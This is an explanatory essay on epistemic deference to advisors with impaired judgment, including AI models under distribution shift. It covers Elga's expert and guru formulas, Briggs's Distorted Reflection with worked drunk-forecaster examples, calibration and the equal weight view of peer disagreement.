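# Epistemic deference to advisors with impaired judgment, including AI models under distribution shift

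## Two ways an advisor can fall short: information and judgment

Epistemic deference means letting someone else's opinion fix or guide one's own because it is hers. People defer to doctors, weather forecasters, reference books and now AI models. Philosophers who study deference mostly work with credences, which are degrees of belief from 0 to 1. Someone with credence 0.6 in rain thinks rain is somewhat more likely than not. An advisor's credence can deserve less than full trust for two reasons. She may lack relevant evidence, which is a problem with her information, or she may have the evidence but draw poor conclusions from it, which is a problem with her judgment.

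### Experts and gurus

Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, illustrates the difference with a weather forecaster. Suppose first that you trust her completely. When you learn that her credence in rain is 60%, you make yours 60% too, and you would do the same with any of her other opinions about the weather. You are assuming that she has all the weather information you have and more, and that she forms sensible opinions from it.

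Now suppose that she is sober and competent, but you have been secretly seeding the clouds. Her credence in rain is 5%. Copying that figure would be a mistake, since you know something that makes rain much more likely. Or suppose that she has all the charts and you are hiding nothing from her, but you can see that she is very drunk. Copying her would be a mistake then too, though nothing is missing from her evidence.

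To say exactly what changes between these cases, Elga uses conditional probability. The conditional probability of H given E, written P(H | E), is the probability of H on the supposition that E is true. To find it, throw out every possibility in which E is false and see what share of the remainder has H true. Let P stand for your credences and P′ for a full set of credences that the advisor might turn out to have. You treat her as an *expert* if, for every claim H and every such P′,

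P(H | advisor has P′) = P′(H).

The left side is your credence in H on the supposition that her credences are P′, and the right side is her credence in H. The definition describes your attitude to her and leaves open whether she deserves it. Roussos (2020), in *Expert deference as a belief revision schema*, points out that definitions of this type are little help for finding out who is an expert.

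The cloud-seeding case needs a different formula. You treat her as a *guru* if, for every such H and P′,

P(H | advisor has P′) = P′(H | X),

with X standing for whatever relevant information you have and she lacks. You adopt the credence she would have in H if someone told her X.

Suppose the forecaster spreads her credence evenly over 1,000 possible days. It rains on 50 of them, so her credence in rain is 5%. Someone has seeded the clouds on 10 of the days, and it rains on 7 of those 10, so her credence in rain conditional on seeding is 70%. If you know the clouds were seeded and you treat her as a guru, you will adopt the 70%. You don't have to tell her about the seeding, because her credences already include her opinion about what seeding would do, and you supply the fact that it happened.

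The guru formula doesn't help with the drunk forecaster. Suppose a sober reading of her charts would put the chance of rain at 20%, but she announces 90%. You know nothing about the weather that she doesn't, so X is empty, P′(H | X) equals P′(H), and both formulas set your credence at 90%. You could try including her drunkenness in X, since you know about it and she may not. But P′(H | X) would then reflect a drunk person's opinion of how much drink should alter a forecast. If she believes she forecasts perfectly well after a bottle of wine, the answer will still be close to 90%. The guru formula relies on her conditional credences, which come from the same judgment you have reason to doubt.

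Hall (2004), in *Two mistakes about credence and chance*, draws a related distinction while discussing how objective chances should guide belief. A "database expert" deserves deference for what she knows. An "analyst expert" deserves it because she is good at weighing how one proposition bears on another. Elga's guru is close to Hall's analyst, since you supply the evidence and defer to the other person's assessment of it. The drunk forecaster still has the database but has lost her skill at analysis. Another meteorologist may do best to take her charts and ignore her opinion. Most people cannot read the charts, so they have to decide how much weight to give a badly reasoned opinion from a well-informed person.

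### The future self as an advisor

The same two faults turn up when the advisor is oneself at a later date. In 1984 the philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed a principle called Reflection, according to which you should treat your future self as an expert. Van Fraassen (1995), in *Belief and the Problem of Ulysses and the Sirens*, restates it for precise credences as

P(A | p_t(A) = x) = x,

where p_t(A) is the credence you will have in A at the later time t. On the supposition that tomorrow you will be 25% confident of rain, you should be 25% confident now. If you expect to have some precise credence tomorrow, it follows that your present credence should equal the average of the credences you might then have, each weighted by how likely you think it is.

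Van Fraassen argues for a more general version of the principle using his own example of a forecaster, who announces a 50% chance of rain on the six o'clock news and revises the figure overnight for the morning broadcast. Suppose a listener learns from the forecaster's manual of procedures that every possible run of overnight data leads to a morning figure below 20%. The evening figure is defective, because the forecaster's methods guarantee that it will come down. Van Fraassen concludes that a person's present opinion must lie within the range of opinions they think they may come to hold. Anyone who revises beliefs by conditionalization, replacing P(H) with P(H | E) on learning E, satisfies this requirement.

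Critics have made two main complaints about Reflection, which match the two faults in the forecaster. The first is about forgetting. In Elga's example, which follows one of William Talbott's, Joe knows that he had sushi for breakfast this morning but expects that in a year he will have forgotten and will doubt it. Reflection implies that he should doubt it now, which is absurd. The second complaint is about impairment. In an example from David Christensen, Bob expects to be drunk at midnight and to feel sure, because he is drunk, that he can drive perfectly. It would be reckless of him to adopt that confidence in advance.

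Elga's guru formula gives the right answer in Joe's case. If his future self were given the vivid memory of breakfast that Joe has now, that self would be confident about the sushi, so Joe should be confident too. Some other predictable changes of mind also come from losing information. You are waiting for a train that you think has a 50% chance of ever coming, and you are sure that if it comes, it will come in exactly an hour. You have no watch. After fifty-five minutes you will be unsure whether the hour is up, and your confidence may have slipped to 40%. You can foresee the slip, but it gives you no reason to lower your confidence now. Your later self will be reasoning well without knowing the time, and the remedy is to ask what that self would believe given that exactly fifty-five minutes have passed. Predictable drift in an opinion is therefore not enough to diagnose impaired judgment.

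This treatment does not work for Bob's case. Van Fraassen tries to reconcile the case with Reflection without amending the principle. If the person's future state is bad enough, like talking in his sleep or repeating what a hypnotist has planted, his words do not express an opinion, so Reflection does not apply. If the state is less bad, the forewarned person should resolve to manage his opinions properly when the time comes, and can then rely on them. Van Fraassen himself raises an awkward case between these two, a diner who has drunk an aperitif, a bottle or two of Bordeaux and a large brandy, and who talks confidently of driving home.

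Even if this defense works for one's own future self, it does not carry over to other people. You cannot resolve on the forecaster's behalf that she will stay sober. It also seems wrong to treat her slurred forecast as no opinion at all, because a drunk meteorologist with good charts may still do better than a sober person with none. Spohn (2023) describes it as well known that Reflection holds only under restrictions. Briggs (2009), in *Partial Belief and Expert Testimony*, defends a qualified version, which corrects the later opinion for its expected errors, and argues that a person who violates Reflection shows self-doubt rather than incoherence. That seems to describe Bob correctly, since his present opinions are coherent and include the belief that he will be a poor judge at midnight.

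### Elga's two questions

Few advisors deserve complete deference. If your trusted forecaster became confident that it would rain eggplants tomorrow, you would conclude that she had gone mad, so your deference to her always had limits. Elga adds that you should not trust even a perfect advisor absolutely, since you cannot be certain of your ability to recognize good advisors. In practice, people need an account of partial deference, where the advisor's opinion guides them without replacing their own.

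Elga splits that problem into two questions. The first is how good the advisor's judgment is: worthless, about as good as yours, or better than yours but imperfect. The second is what you should do with her opinion, given that rating. Elga answers only the second, with the "equal weight view", which ties the weight you give her opinion to how likely you thought she was to be right before you worked through the disputed issue. Elga offers no substantive answer to the first question, which is huge and varies from field to field. Rating a dentist, for example, has little in common with rating a gossipy neighbor. Elga compares the question's scope to that of asking when a body of evidence supports a hypothesis.

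A philosophy paper can reasonably stop there, but the omission matters a good deal to anyone who has to use the result. A rule for partial deference takes the advisor's reliability rating as an input. Someone told to discount the drunk forecaster in proportion to the forecaster's unreliability still has to find out how unreliable a forecaster becomes after a bottle of wine.

### Calibration

The obvious way to rate an advisor is by her record, and the usual test of a record of probabilities is calibration. An advisor is calibrated if her stated confidence matches how often she is right. If a calibrated forecaster announced a 70% chance of rain on 200 days, it will have rained on about 140 of them. If it rained on only 100, she was overconfident, and a listener who knew this could treat her 70% forecasts as 50%.

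According to Roussos, people who defer to an uncalibrated expert are treating her as if she were calibrated. Roussos thinks this is often a sensible idealization, because experts are frequently the best guide available and, although we know their figures differ somewhat from the true frequencies, we don't know in which direction. This defense works well for ordinary experts but is much weaker for an impaired one, because we may have a fair idea of the direction of her error. Bob, for example, expects to be overconfident about his driving at midnight.

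A calibrated advisor can be nearly useless. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain every morning will be calibrated over the long run, but she will never help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella. Van Fraassen makes a similar point, that listeners want forecasts to be informative as well as right. Calibration is also a property of an advisor over a set of cases, so two hundred forecasts she made sober are poor evidence about one she makes drunk.

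### Distribution shift

AI models raise this second difficulty constantly. Developers produce a model by adjusting a program on many example cases until its answers are good, then measure its accuracy and calibration on cases they held back. These measurements describe how the model performs on similar cases. *Distribution shift* is a difference between the cases developers trained or tested a model on and the cases it is now used for. It has three main kinds, all of which people face too.

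Covariate shift is a change in the mix of cases that leaves the right answer to any given case the same. For example, a property valuer who has spent her career on city flats starts work in a farming district. Her arrival doesn't change what any house would sell for, but most of the houses she now sees are of a type she has hardly ever priced, and she has to apply to them rules of thumb she developed for flats.

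The frequency of outcomes can change, which is called label shift. Suppose that 80% of patients with flu have a fever, and 10% of a doctor's other patients do. In a quiet month, 5% of her patients have flu. Out of 1,000 patients, 40 have flu and a fever, and 95 have a fever from something else, so a feverish patient has about a 30% chance of having flu. Then an epidemic raises the share of patients with flu to 30%. Flu causes fever as often as before, but a feverish patient now has about a 77% chance of having flu. If the doctor still estimates 30%, she will be badly wrong, even though she understands the symptom as well as before.

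Finally, the relation between evidence and answer can itself change, which is called concept shift. Van Fraassen's example of people who predict rain from the pain in their chilblains illustrates this, though he uses it for another purpose. If their chilblains get worse, a level of pain that used to indicate rain no longer does, and they need to feel stronger pain before predicting rain. The old rule is now wrong even for a case that looks exactly like the old ones. Actual shifts often combine several types. For example, a hospital that adopts a diagnostic model from elsewhere may have older patients, more disease and a different make of scanner.

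A model that meets such a shift can resemble the drunk forecaster. The question and the model's training may together contain enough information for a competent person to answer correctly. But the model learned how to get from evidence to answers on other cases, and its method may fail on this one. Its stated confidence comes from the same training, so it may stay high while accuracy falls, much as Bob's does at midnight. How far this happens in practice has to be measured.

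The comparison fails in some cases, because a shift can also leave a model short of information. The doctor in the epidemic may not have heard about it. She is then like the forecaster who does not know about the cloud seeding, and the guru formula applies. If she is told that three patients in ten now have flu and her estimate for a feverish patient rises to about 77%, she was missing a fact. If she accepts the news and still says 30%, the problem is her judgment. A user can run the same test on a model by adding the missing fact to the question, which is worth doing before concluding that the model reasons badly. Concept shift can cause a failure of information or of judgment, depending on whether the model could have known that the old relation no longer holds.

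The model's case is also harder because there may never have been a time when it would have handled the unfamiliar cases properly. It is the same program that did well on the test, and its impairment is a drop in quality from the test cases to the new ones. Drink, by contrast, takes away an ability that the forecaster has on other days, so one can ask what she would have said about the same charts when sober. Elga's listener can also see that she is drunk, whereas someone who asks a model a question usually cannot directly see how far that question lies from anything its developers tested.

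## Correcting an opinion for the advisor's expected errors

Bob would be wrong to apply Reflection to his midnight confidence that he can drive, and the guru formula cannot correct the error. *Distorted Reflection* (Briggs 2009) proposes estimating how far the later confidence will exceed what the evidence supports and subtracting that amount. Briggs begins with cases that need no correction.

### When to adopt a later opinion unchanged

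Let Cr0 stand for your credences now and Cr1 for your credences at some later time. In between you will learn something. Make a list of everything you might learn, B1, B2 and so on, such that exactly one item on the list will turn out to be your total new evidence. Briggs's *Qualified Reflection* principle is then

Cr0(A | Cr1(A) = r) = r,

provided that, for every B on the list, you are now certain that

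(i) your later credence in A given B will be the same as your present one, and

(ii) if you later become sure of B, then B is true.

The equation is ordinary Reflection, and the conditions restrict when it applies. Condition (i) means you are certain you will update correctly. If you now think a falling barometer would make rain 80% likely, you are certain you will still think so when you look at the barometer. Condition (ii) means you are certain you will update on true evidence. For example, you are certain that if you become sure the barometer is falling, it will be falling.

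Given both conditions, Reflection follows from the rules of probability. Suppose that tomorrow you will be 60% confident of rain. Several different pieces of evidence might make you that confident. By condition (i), supposing any one of them true would make you 60% confident today. By condition (ii), whichever one you come to believe will be true. So when you suppose that you will be 60% confident tomorrow, you are supposing that one of them is true, and your present credence in rain given any of them is 60%. Briggs also assumes that you know your own present credences and can reasonably be certain that conditionalization is the right way to update.

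The conditions are about what a person is certain of, so she can fail to meet them without ever reasoning badly. Van Fraassen argued that anyone who conditionalizes will satisfy Reflection. Briggs cites Jonathan Weisberg's reply that this argument confuses the opinions a person might really come to hold with the ones she thinks she might come to hold. Bob may in fact stay sober and think clearly all night, but if he suspects this afternoon that he won't, he has no obligation to treat his midnight self as an expert.

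Where the conditions do hold, the principle can be demanding. Luc Bovens described a scientist at a small-town university who believes she has strong evidence for a groundbreaking hypothesis. She knows that most small-town scientists come to doubt their supposed discoveries after three months, and that they are right to. Briggs argues that if she is certain she will respond properly to true evidence, then on the supposition that she will end up 1% confident in her hypothesis, she should be 1% confident already, even before the contrary evidence arrives.

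### Subtracting the expected error

Hardly anyone can be certain of updating correctly, and Qualified Reflection gives no advice to a person with even a slight doubt. Briggs therefore adds a second principle, *Distorted Reflection*, which covers the other cases:

Cr0(A | Cr1(A) = r) = r − D_r.

D_r is the amount by which you expect r to exceed the credence that your later evidence will support. Suppose that tomorrow you will be 80% confident of rain, and that, given this, you think there is a three-quarters chance that your evidence will support 80% and a one-quarter chance that you will have misjudged it and it will support only 40%. The excess is then either 0 or 40 points. D_r is the weighted average, 10 points, so your credence in rain on this supposition should be 70%.

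Briggs's general definition takes the same average over every possible body of evidence. Write W for the combination of one item B from the list with the fact that your later credence in A is r. Then

D_r = Σ [r − Cr0(A | W)] × Cr0(W) / Cr0(Cr1(A) = r),

where Σ means "add up over every W". The square bracket is the excess if W is true, and the rest is the probability of W given that you have arrived at r. D_r is negative if you expect your later self to be too cautious.

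The subscript matters because each value of r has its own correction. Briggs gives the example of a scientific hypothesis that is hard to verify. If you believe it to degree 0.45 tomorrow, you could well have observed soundly and updated reasonably, but if you are certain of it, you have more likely made a mistake.

### The flying drug

David Christensen imagines a drug called LSQ that makes people 99% confident they can fly by flapping their arms. If you are certain that you will take it before tomorrow, the Reflection principle implies that you should be 99% confident today that you can fly.

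Suppose first that nothing you could learn by tomorrow would justify 0.99 confidence that you can fly, and that having this confidence has no bearing on whether you can. Then tomorrow's evidence will support your current credence, say 0.001. The excess is 0.99 − 0.001 = 0.989, and subtracting it from 0.99 gives 0.001 again. Your future belief therefore doesn't change your current credence, which seems right.

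Briggs also considers a version in which the belief that you can fly might be justified. There is a very small chance that God will descend from the clouds and announce that you can fly, which would justify 99% confidence. Any other evidence would leave you at 0.1%. You will update correctly on whatever you believe, but if you take LSQ, you will believe the announcement happened whether or not it did. The drug now works by supplying false evidence, so condition (ii) fails instead of condition (i). You are also no longer sure that you will take the drug.

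On these assumptions,

D_0.99 = 0.989 × P(drug and no announcement) / [P(drug and no announcement) + P(announcement)].

The fraction is the probability that your later confidence came from the drug alone. Suppose the chance of an announcement is one in a thousand. If the chance that you will take the drug is 10%, then learning that you will be 99% confident should make you about 1% confident now. If the chance that you will take the drug is also one in a thousand, you should be about 50% confident now, because your later confidence is much more likely to have come from a real announcement.

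### From a future self to another advisor

Briggs states these principles for a person's own later credences, so applying them to a forecaster is an extension. Briggs remarks at the end of the thesis that nothing crucial depends on the credences being one's own, and that the discussion could be adapted to disagreement between people. In the extended formula, Cr1 is the advisor's credence function, and D_r is how far you expect her announced figure to exceed what her evidence supports.

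According to the thesis, a later self can go wrong in three ways. She may not know something relevant that you know now, she may weigh the evidence badly, or she may be misinformed. A forecaster can fail in the same ways. She may not know that you seeded the clouds, she may be drunk, or her barometer may be broken.

One of Briggs's examples already depends on another person's testimony. You are 90% sure that your friend Persi, a magician, knows how a fair coin landed. If he doesn't know, he will guess, so there is a 5% chance that he guesses wrongly. He is so persuasive that you will become certain of heads if he says "heads". D_1 is therefore 0.05, and learning that you will become certain of heads should make you 95% confident of heads now. Briggs then supposes that Persi talks faster when he is guessing, and that you will believe him regardless. You should be 50% confident after a quick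 "heads" and 100% confident after a slow one, but only a tenth of his "heads" announcements are quick, so your certainty is still 5 points too high on average.

The extension changes condition (i), which requires a later self to connect evidence with conclusions as you do now. You would not want a meteorologist to reason as you do, since she reads charts better than you can, which is why you consult her. For her, the sensible standard is what she would conclude from the same charts when sober. To use this standard, you need to know how her sober forecasts have turned out, but not what the charts support.

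You also have to decide whether an unfamiliar way of reasoning is a fault at all. Briggs imagines an agnostic who is thinking of enrolling at William James University, where all the professors are voluntarists about belief, which roughly means they think people may choose what to believe. The agnostic expects to leave 90% confident that God exists. If the training ruins people's standards, the agnostic should give that future confidence little weight. If it makes them sensitive to evidence they used to miss, the agnostic should become 90% confident now. If it does some of both, the right response lies in between. A listener has to make the same judgment about an advisor from another school of thought.

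The extension is in one respect easier to defend than the original, because van Fraassen's Dutch book argument for Reflection does not apply to other advisors. The argument shows that a person who violates Reflection will accept bets that together lose money whatever happens. Suppose you are 0.1% confident today that you can fly and will be 99% confident tomorrow. Today you would accept 10 cents for a ticket that pays $100 if you can fly, and tomorrow you would buy it back for $99, losing $98.90 whether or not you can fly. The loss depends on your later self really having the belief you expect, which is why Briggs attributes it to self-doubt. If a drunk stranger buys the ticket for $99 instead, she bears the loss.

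### A forecaster who may be drunk

Suppose your own credence in rain tomorrow is 50%. When the forecaster is sober, she announces 90% on half of evenings and 10% on the rest. Her sober forecasts are calibrated, so rain follows nine in ten of her "90%" forecasts and one in ten of her "10%" forecasts. There is a 40% chance that drinking has spoiled tonight's forecast. Her drinking is independent of the weather, and you see only the number she announces.

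How much you should trust the number depends on how drinking affects her. The table covers 1,000 such evenings, 600 sober and 400 drunk, under three different effects of drinking.

| Evenings | She announces 90% | Rain follows | She announces 10% | Rain follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 sober | 300 | 270 | 300 | 30 |
| 400 drunk, tossing a coin between the figures | 200 | 100 | 200 | 100 |
| 400 drunk, always announcing 90% | 400 | 200 | 0 | 0 |
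| 400 drunk, reading the charts backward | 200 | 20 | 200 | 180 |

Take the coin-tosser first. Bayes' theorem gives

P(rain | "90%") = P("90%" | rain) × P(rain) / P("90%").

Before a wet day, she announces 90% nine times in ten if sober and half the time if drunk, so P("90%" | rain) = 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.74. She announces 90% on half of all evenings, wet or dry, so P("90%") = 0.5. The probability of rain after she announces 90% is therefore 0.74 × 0.5 / 0.5, or 74%. This matches the table, where she announces 90% on 500 evenings and rain follows 370 of them. By the same reasoning, a forecast of 10% implies a 26% chance of rain. In Briggs's notation, D_0.9 is 0.16 and D_0.1 is −0.16.

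If she always announces 90% when drunk, then P("90%" | rain) = 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.94, and P("90%") = 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.7. After a forecast of 90%, your credence in rain should be 0.94 × 0.5 / 0.7, or about 67%. After a forecast of 10%, it should be 10%, because she announces 10% only when sober.

The two forecasters are drunk equally often, so the difference comes from how much you learn about her condition from each announcement. When the coin-tosser announces 90%, the chance that she is drunk remains 40%. When the other forecaster announces 90%, that chance rises to 400 in 700, or 57%, and when she announces 10%, it falls to zero. Neither forecaster's drunk announcements carry any information about rain, so your credence should be an average of her figure and your own 50%, weighted by the chances that she is sober and that she is drunk, respectively. For the second forecaster,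 those weights depend on which figure she announces.

You could not tell any of this from her overall record. If you predict rain whenever a forecaster announces 90% and a dry day whenever she announces 10%, you will be right on 740 days in 1,000 with either the coin-tosser or the forecaster who always announces 90% when drunk. A listener who knew only that figure might apply the same discount to both, and would then wrongly doubt the second forecaster's "10%" and put too much trust in her "90%".

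If you don't know which effect drinking has on her, you can average over the possibilities. When the coin-tossing and the fixed "90%" seem equally likely, you should expect her to announce 90% on 600 evenings in 1,000, with rain following on 420 of those 600. You should therefore be 70% confident of rain when she says 90%, and 20% confident when she says 10%.

The right correction also depends on how likely rain was to begin with. If the coin-tosser forecasts in a dry season, when your credence in rain starts at 20%, she must announce 90% on only one sober evening in eight to stay calibrated. Over 2,000 evenings, she makes that forecast 150 times sober, with rain after 135 of them, and 400 times drunk, with rain after 80. Rain therefore follows 215 of her 550 forecasts of 90%, so such a forecast supports a credence of only 39%. The figure is this low because she makes most of these forecasts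 when drunk. Elga's example of a forecast that it will rain eggplants is an extreme case, because the claim is so improbable that the announcement mainly shows that something is wrong with the forecaster.

People seem to reason in a broadly similar way. Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch tested a model by Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann in which a listener revises her opinions of the claim and the source together. As the model predicts, participants changed their estimate of a source's reliability after it made a positive report about something unlikely. *Formal models of source reliability* (Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn, 2021) compares Bovens and Hartmann's model with one by Erik Olsson and reports that subtle differences in their assumptions make the models behave differently.

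### Errors a listener can decode

Now suppose the forecaster drinks every night, and drinking always inflates her figures in the same way. When the charts support 90% she announces 99%, and when they support 10% she announces 40%. You know this from her past forecasts, so you can set your credence at 90% when you hear 99% and at 10% when you hear 40%, just as you would have done after hearing a sober forecast.

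You have to correct her "40%" by 30 points, more than for either of the other drunk forecasters, yet you lose no information. The size of D_r is therefore a poor measure of how much damage an impairment has done. Damage occurs when different readings of the charts lead to the same announcement. If drink makes her say 90% whatever she reads, you can't recover the reading, but if each reading produces its own distorted figure, you can recover it with a conversion table.

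Real conversion tables are rarely so exact. An earlier rule adjusts a degree of belief to fit evidence about one's own reliability, and *Bayesian Re-Calibration* (Roush, 2017) extends it to cases where that evidence is uncertain. The paper applies the rule to disagreement between peers and to hypoxia, a shortage of oxygen that can impair thinking. If you think the forecaster's "99%" is equally likely to stand for 90% or 70%, you should be 80% confident of rain.

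Often only the direction of the error is well known. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Self-Doubt* describes a witness who saw a murder at close range and is confident that the killer is number 3 in the line-up. The witness then learns that eyewitnesses are generally overconfident, especially if they were under stress. The entry notes that it is not obvious what general rule the witness should use to weigh this information against the memory. Distorted Reflection at least gives the form of an answer, which is to adjust the confidence by the expected error. If the witness was 95% confident, and witnesses that confident are right 75% of the time, the correction is 20 points. The memory still counts for a good deal, since 75% is far higher than the probability the witness should give number 3 without it.

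### An advisor who is usually wrong

The last row of the table describes a forecaster who reads her charts backward when drunk, so she announces 90% when they support 10%, and 10% when they support 90%. If the chance that she is drunk is 0.4, rain follows her "90%" on 290 evenings out of 500, so you should put the chance of rain at 58% when you hear it. That is lower than the coin-tosser's 74% because a "90%" she gives when drunk is evidence against rain.

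If the chance that she is drunk is 0.5, her forecasts are no better or worse than chance. She is least useful in this case, because her forecast should not change your confidence at all. If the chance is 0.8, a forecast of "90%" should lower your confidence from 50% to 26%. If she is drunk every night, it should lower it to 10%, and she is as useful as a sober forecaster to anyone who knows to reverse her figures.

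Elga advises ignoring fakes and fools, which is right for someone whose opinions are unconnected with the truth. But Elga also allows that an advisor can do worse than chance. If a friend has been wrong often enough about related issues, her disagreement should make you more confident in your original view.

It takes a lot of evidence to justify reversing an advisor's opinion. If a forecaster was right on only three of her last ten drunk evenings, that is weak evidence that the opposite of what she says is likely to be true, because someone tossing a coin would do that badly about one time in six. Reversing an opinion also works best when there are only two possible answers. If a drunk doctor is sure to pick a wrong diagnosis from a list of ten, her choice rules out one and leaves nine.

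### Errors that cancel

D_r can be zero even when you expect mistakes. Mitchell Green and Christopher Hitchcock described an agent, Rational Joe, who sometimes overestimates and sometimes underestimates how strongly his evidence supports a claim. He corrects any error he notices, and he expects the errors in each direction to be equally large. Green and Hitchcock concluded that Joe should obey Reflection, and Briggs agrees.

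A forecaster could be like this too. Suppose that when she is drunk and announces 70%, the charts are equally likely to support 90% and 50%. She is always 20 points off, but you should still set your credence at 70%, because you don't know which way to correct it. Briggs calls such a case "something of a lucky evidential coincidence". You can copy her figure this way without having any confidence in her judgment. If you learned that she exaggerates when cheerful, and could hear that she was cheerful tonight, you would have a reason to go below 70%.

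The errors have to cancel for each figure she might announce, not just across all her forecasts. Half of the coin-tosser's forecasts are 90% and half are 10%. They average 50%, which is also how often it rains, so her errors cancel overall. But her "90%" is 16 points too high and her "10%" is 16 points too low, so anyone who adopted either one would be overconfident.

Errors are also less likely to cancel near the ends of the scale. A forecast of 99% can be too low by at most one point but too high by as many as 99. When an advisor claims certainty, any error must be overconfidence. Roussos defended following uncalibrated experts on the grounds that we do not know in which direction they err. That defense is reasonable for a forecast of 60% but much weaker for a forecast of 100%.

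Briggs also has a reservation about using Joe as a model. Most people can see faults in their own thinking that they suspect they cannot correct. For them to trust their future opinions as Joe does would be like copying the angels, who never apologize because they have nothing to apologize for.

### Whether a theorem can give advice

A skeptic can object that Distorted Reflection has no content. If you work through the definition of D_r, it turns out to equal r − Cr0(A | Cr1(A) = r). Put that into the formula and you get

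Cr0(A | Cr1(A) = r) = r − [r − Cr0(A | Cr1(A) = r)],

which is true of any coherent set of credences, sensible or not. Someone who thinks that LSQ really does reveal the power of flight can satisfy it by setting D_0.99 at zero.

Briggs accepts that the principle is a consequence of the probability calculus, and says that it is useful in roughly the way Bayes' theorem is. Both express a quantity that is hard to judge directly in terms of parts that are easier to judge. Few people could say offhand what probability to adopt when a forecaster who may be drunk says "90%". But they may well have some idea of how often she drinks, what she does when drunk and how good her sober forecasts are, and the calculation turns those estimates into 74% or 67%. It can also correct a firm intuition. Many people would apply the same discount to "90%" and "10%", which is a mistake if drink only ever pushes her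 toward "90%".

The defense works only where the parts are easier to judge. Briggs notes that to calculate D_r from its definition, you must know what credence you would give the claim on each possible body of evidence. A layperson who cannot read weather charts does not know this and has to use the forecaster's sober record instead. If there is no such record, the formula still holds, but the listener lacks the inputs to use it.

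The result is also no better than the estimates behind it. A listener who thinks there is a 10% chance that the coin-tossing forecaster has been drinking should be 86% confident of rain after hearing a forecast of "90%", while one who puts that chance at 40% should be only 74% confident. Both have followed Distorted Reflection perfectly, and only evidence about the forecaster's drinking could show which is closer to the truth.

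## Judging impairment without relying on the disputed question

To adjust a forecast because the forecaster is drunk, you need evidence of her drinking that doesn't depend on your own view of the weather, such as slurred speech. Suppose you read the weather charts and conclude that tomorrow will be dry, but she announces a 90% chance of rain. If your conclusion were enough to show that she had misread the charts and was probably drunk, you could dismiss anyone who disagreed with you, and you would never find out that you were the one who had misread them.

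Philosophers have mostly studied this problem through disagreements between people who have the same evidence. They ask what considerations each person may use to decide who has made a mistake.

### The equal weight view

Elga's answer starts with epistemic peers. You count a friend as your peer on a question if you think that, supposing you and she disagree about it, you are equally likely to be mistaken. (Other philosophers define peers as people with equal intelligence, care and knowledge of the evidence.) For example, you and a peer watch a close horse race, and you become confident that Horse A won while she becomes equally confident that Horse B did. On the equal weight view, you should now think it 50% likely that you are right.

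That simple version ignores anything you learn about the conditions. Suppose the weather turns very hot during the race, and you know that your friend, unlike you, can't think clearly in the heat. Before the race, you thought that if you disagreed in hot weather, there was an 80% chance that she would be the one who was wrong. When you do disagree in hot weather, you should be 80% confident that she is wrong.

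Your overall opinion of an advisor can mislead you about a particular disagreement. Suppose you expect a quarter of your disagreements to happen in hot weather, and you expect her to be wrong in 80% of those but only 40% of the others. Out of 100 disagreements, you expect her to be wrong in 20 of the hot-weather ones and 30 of the others. That is half the total, which makes her your peer overall, but you should still favor your own verdict in hot weather and hers otherwise.

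The refined view is therefore

P_new(I am right) = P_prior(I would be right | the circumstances of our disagreement).

Your "prior" assessment of an advisor is the one that sets aside your reasoning about the disputed question and the advisor's opinion on it. It need not come earlier in time, since you may have made up your mind about the question years before you met the advisor. Elga compares this to knowing Jennifer Lopez both in person and from the tabloids, and being asked what you think of her apart from what the tabloids say. The equal weight view also covers advisors you rate above or below yourself. Despite its name, it does not generally tell you to average your credence with the advisor's.

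The circumstances can include how much coffee you and your advisor have each drunk, how confident you both felt, and whether a multiplication involves carrying many 1s, if you know your advisor tends to forget them. They cannot include every step of your own reasoning, because you would have to work through the problem to judge how likely you would be right given all those steps, and the judgment has to be made before you do that.

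Elga considers an apparent counterexample to the view, taken from David Christensen. You and a friend work out your shares of the bill for a modest dinner. You get $28 and she gets $280. Even if you have always thought her as good at arithmetic as you are, it would be silly to give the two answers equal credence. Elga replies that the circumstances of the disagreement include the fact that her answer strikes you as insane. Before doing the sum, you would have said that if you disagreed and her answer seemed insane to you, you would probably be right. So you can favor $28 without using your calculation to prove that she made a mistake.

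Now suppose you learn that $28 seems just as insane to her, and that in past disputes like this each of you has been wrong about half the time. Your confidence should then go back to 50%.

A listener can dismiss the forecast of eggplants on similar grounds, because anyone can tell that such forecasts are wrong without reading the charts.

### Bootstrapping

Elga argues for the view mainly by considering what would happen if you favored your own verdicts. Suppose you and your peer disagree about 100 races, neither of you learns the results, and in each case you can reasonably be 70% confident that you are right. You should then expect that you were right about 70 races and she was right about 30. If you treat the races as independent, you should be over 99.99% confident that you were right about more than half. That would be excellent evidence that you are the better judge.

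But you have only compared your verdicts with hers, which is no evidence of who was right. Elga concludes that it was unreasonable to be 70% confident in the first place. The same argument works against any figure above 50%, and a similar one works against figures below it. This holds even if you really were the better judge, because comparing verdicts would not have shown it.

Epistemologists call this kind of reasoning bootstrapping. They first discussed it as a problem for reliabilism, the theory that a reliable method can give you knowledge even if you don't know that it is reliable. If reliabilism is true, someone could look at a series of red walls, conclude each time that the wall is red and that her eyes were right about it, and end up knowing that her color vision is good without checking it against anything else. Similarly, a listener who counts every disagreement as the forecaster's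 mistake will conclude that the forecaster is impaired, however well she forecasts.

### Extra weight and right reasons

Some philosophers reject the equal weight view because it seems to leave people with too little trust in themselves. If you have 99 peers, your own careful thinking gets only a hundredth of the total weight. According to the extra weight view, you may give your own opinion more weight than a peer's because it is yours, so when she disagrees you should move toward her, but less than halfway.

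Elga accepts the consequence about the 99 peers and points out that it seems right in arithmetic. If your answer to a sum differs from the one that 99 equally skilled people all got, you should believe theirs. In *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, Kelly attacks the equal weight view but agrees that bootstrapping is a serious problem for the extra weight view. The worse of two judges could use disagreements caused by her own mistakes as evidence that she is the better one.

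On the right-reasons view, which Kelly proposed in 2005, how you should respond to a disagreement depends on who has read the evidence correctly, and your own opinion has no special status. Suppose you and a colleague share evidence that makes a hypothesis 20% likely. You judge this correctly and set your credence at 0.2, while your colleague misjudges the evidence and arrives at 0.8. If you give each other equal weight, you will both move to 0.5. On the right-reasons view, you should stay at 0.2 and your colleague should move to 0.2.

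Kelly finds it implausible that the person who was right should have to move as far as the person who was wrong. It also seems odd that the original evidence should stop mattering once people have reacted to it. In another of Kelly's examples, the evidence supports a credence of 0.3, but two peers arrive at 0.7 and 0.9. They then split the difference at 0.8. On the equal weight view, 0.8 is now the reasonable credence for both of them, though neither had good grounds for one so high.

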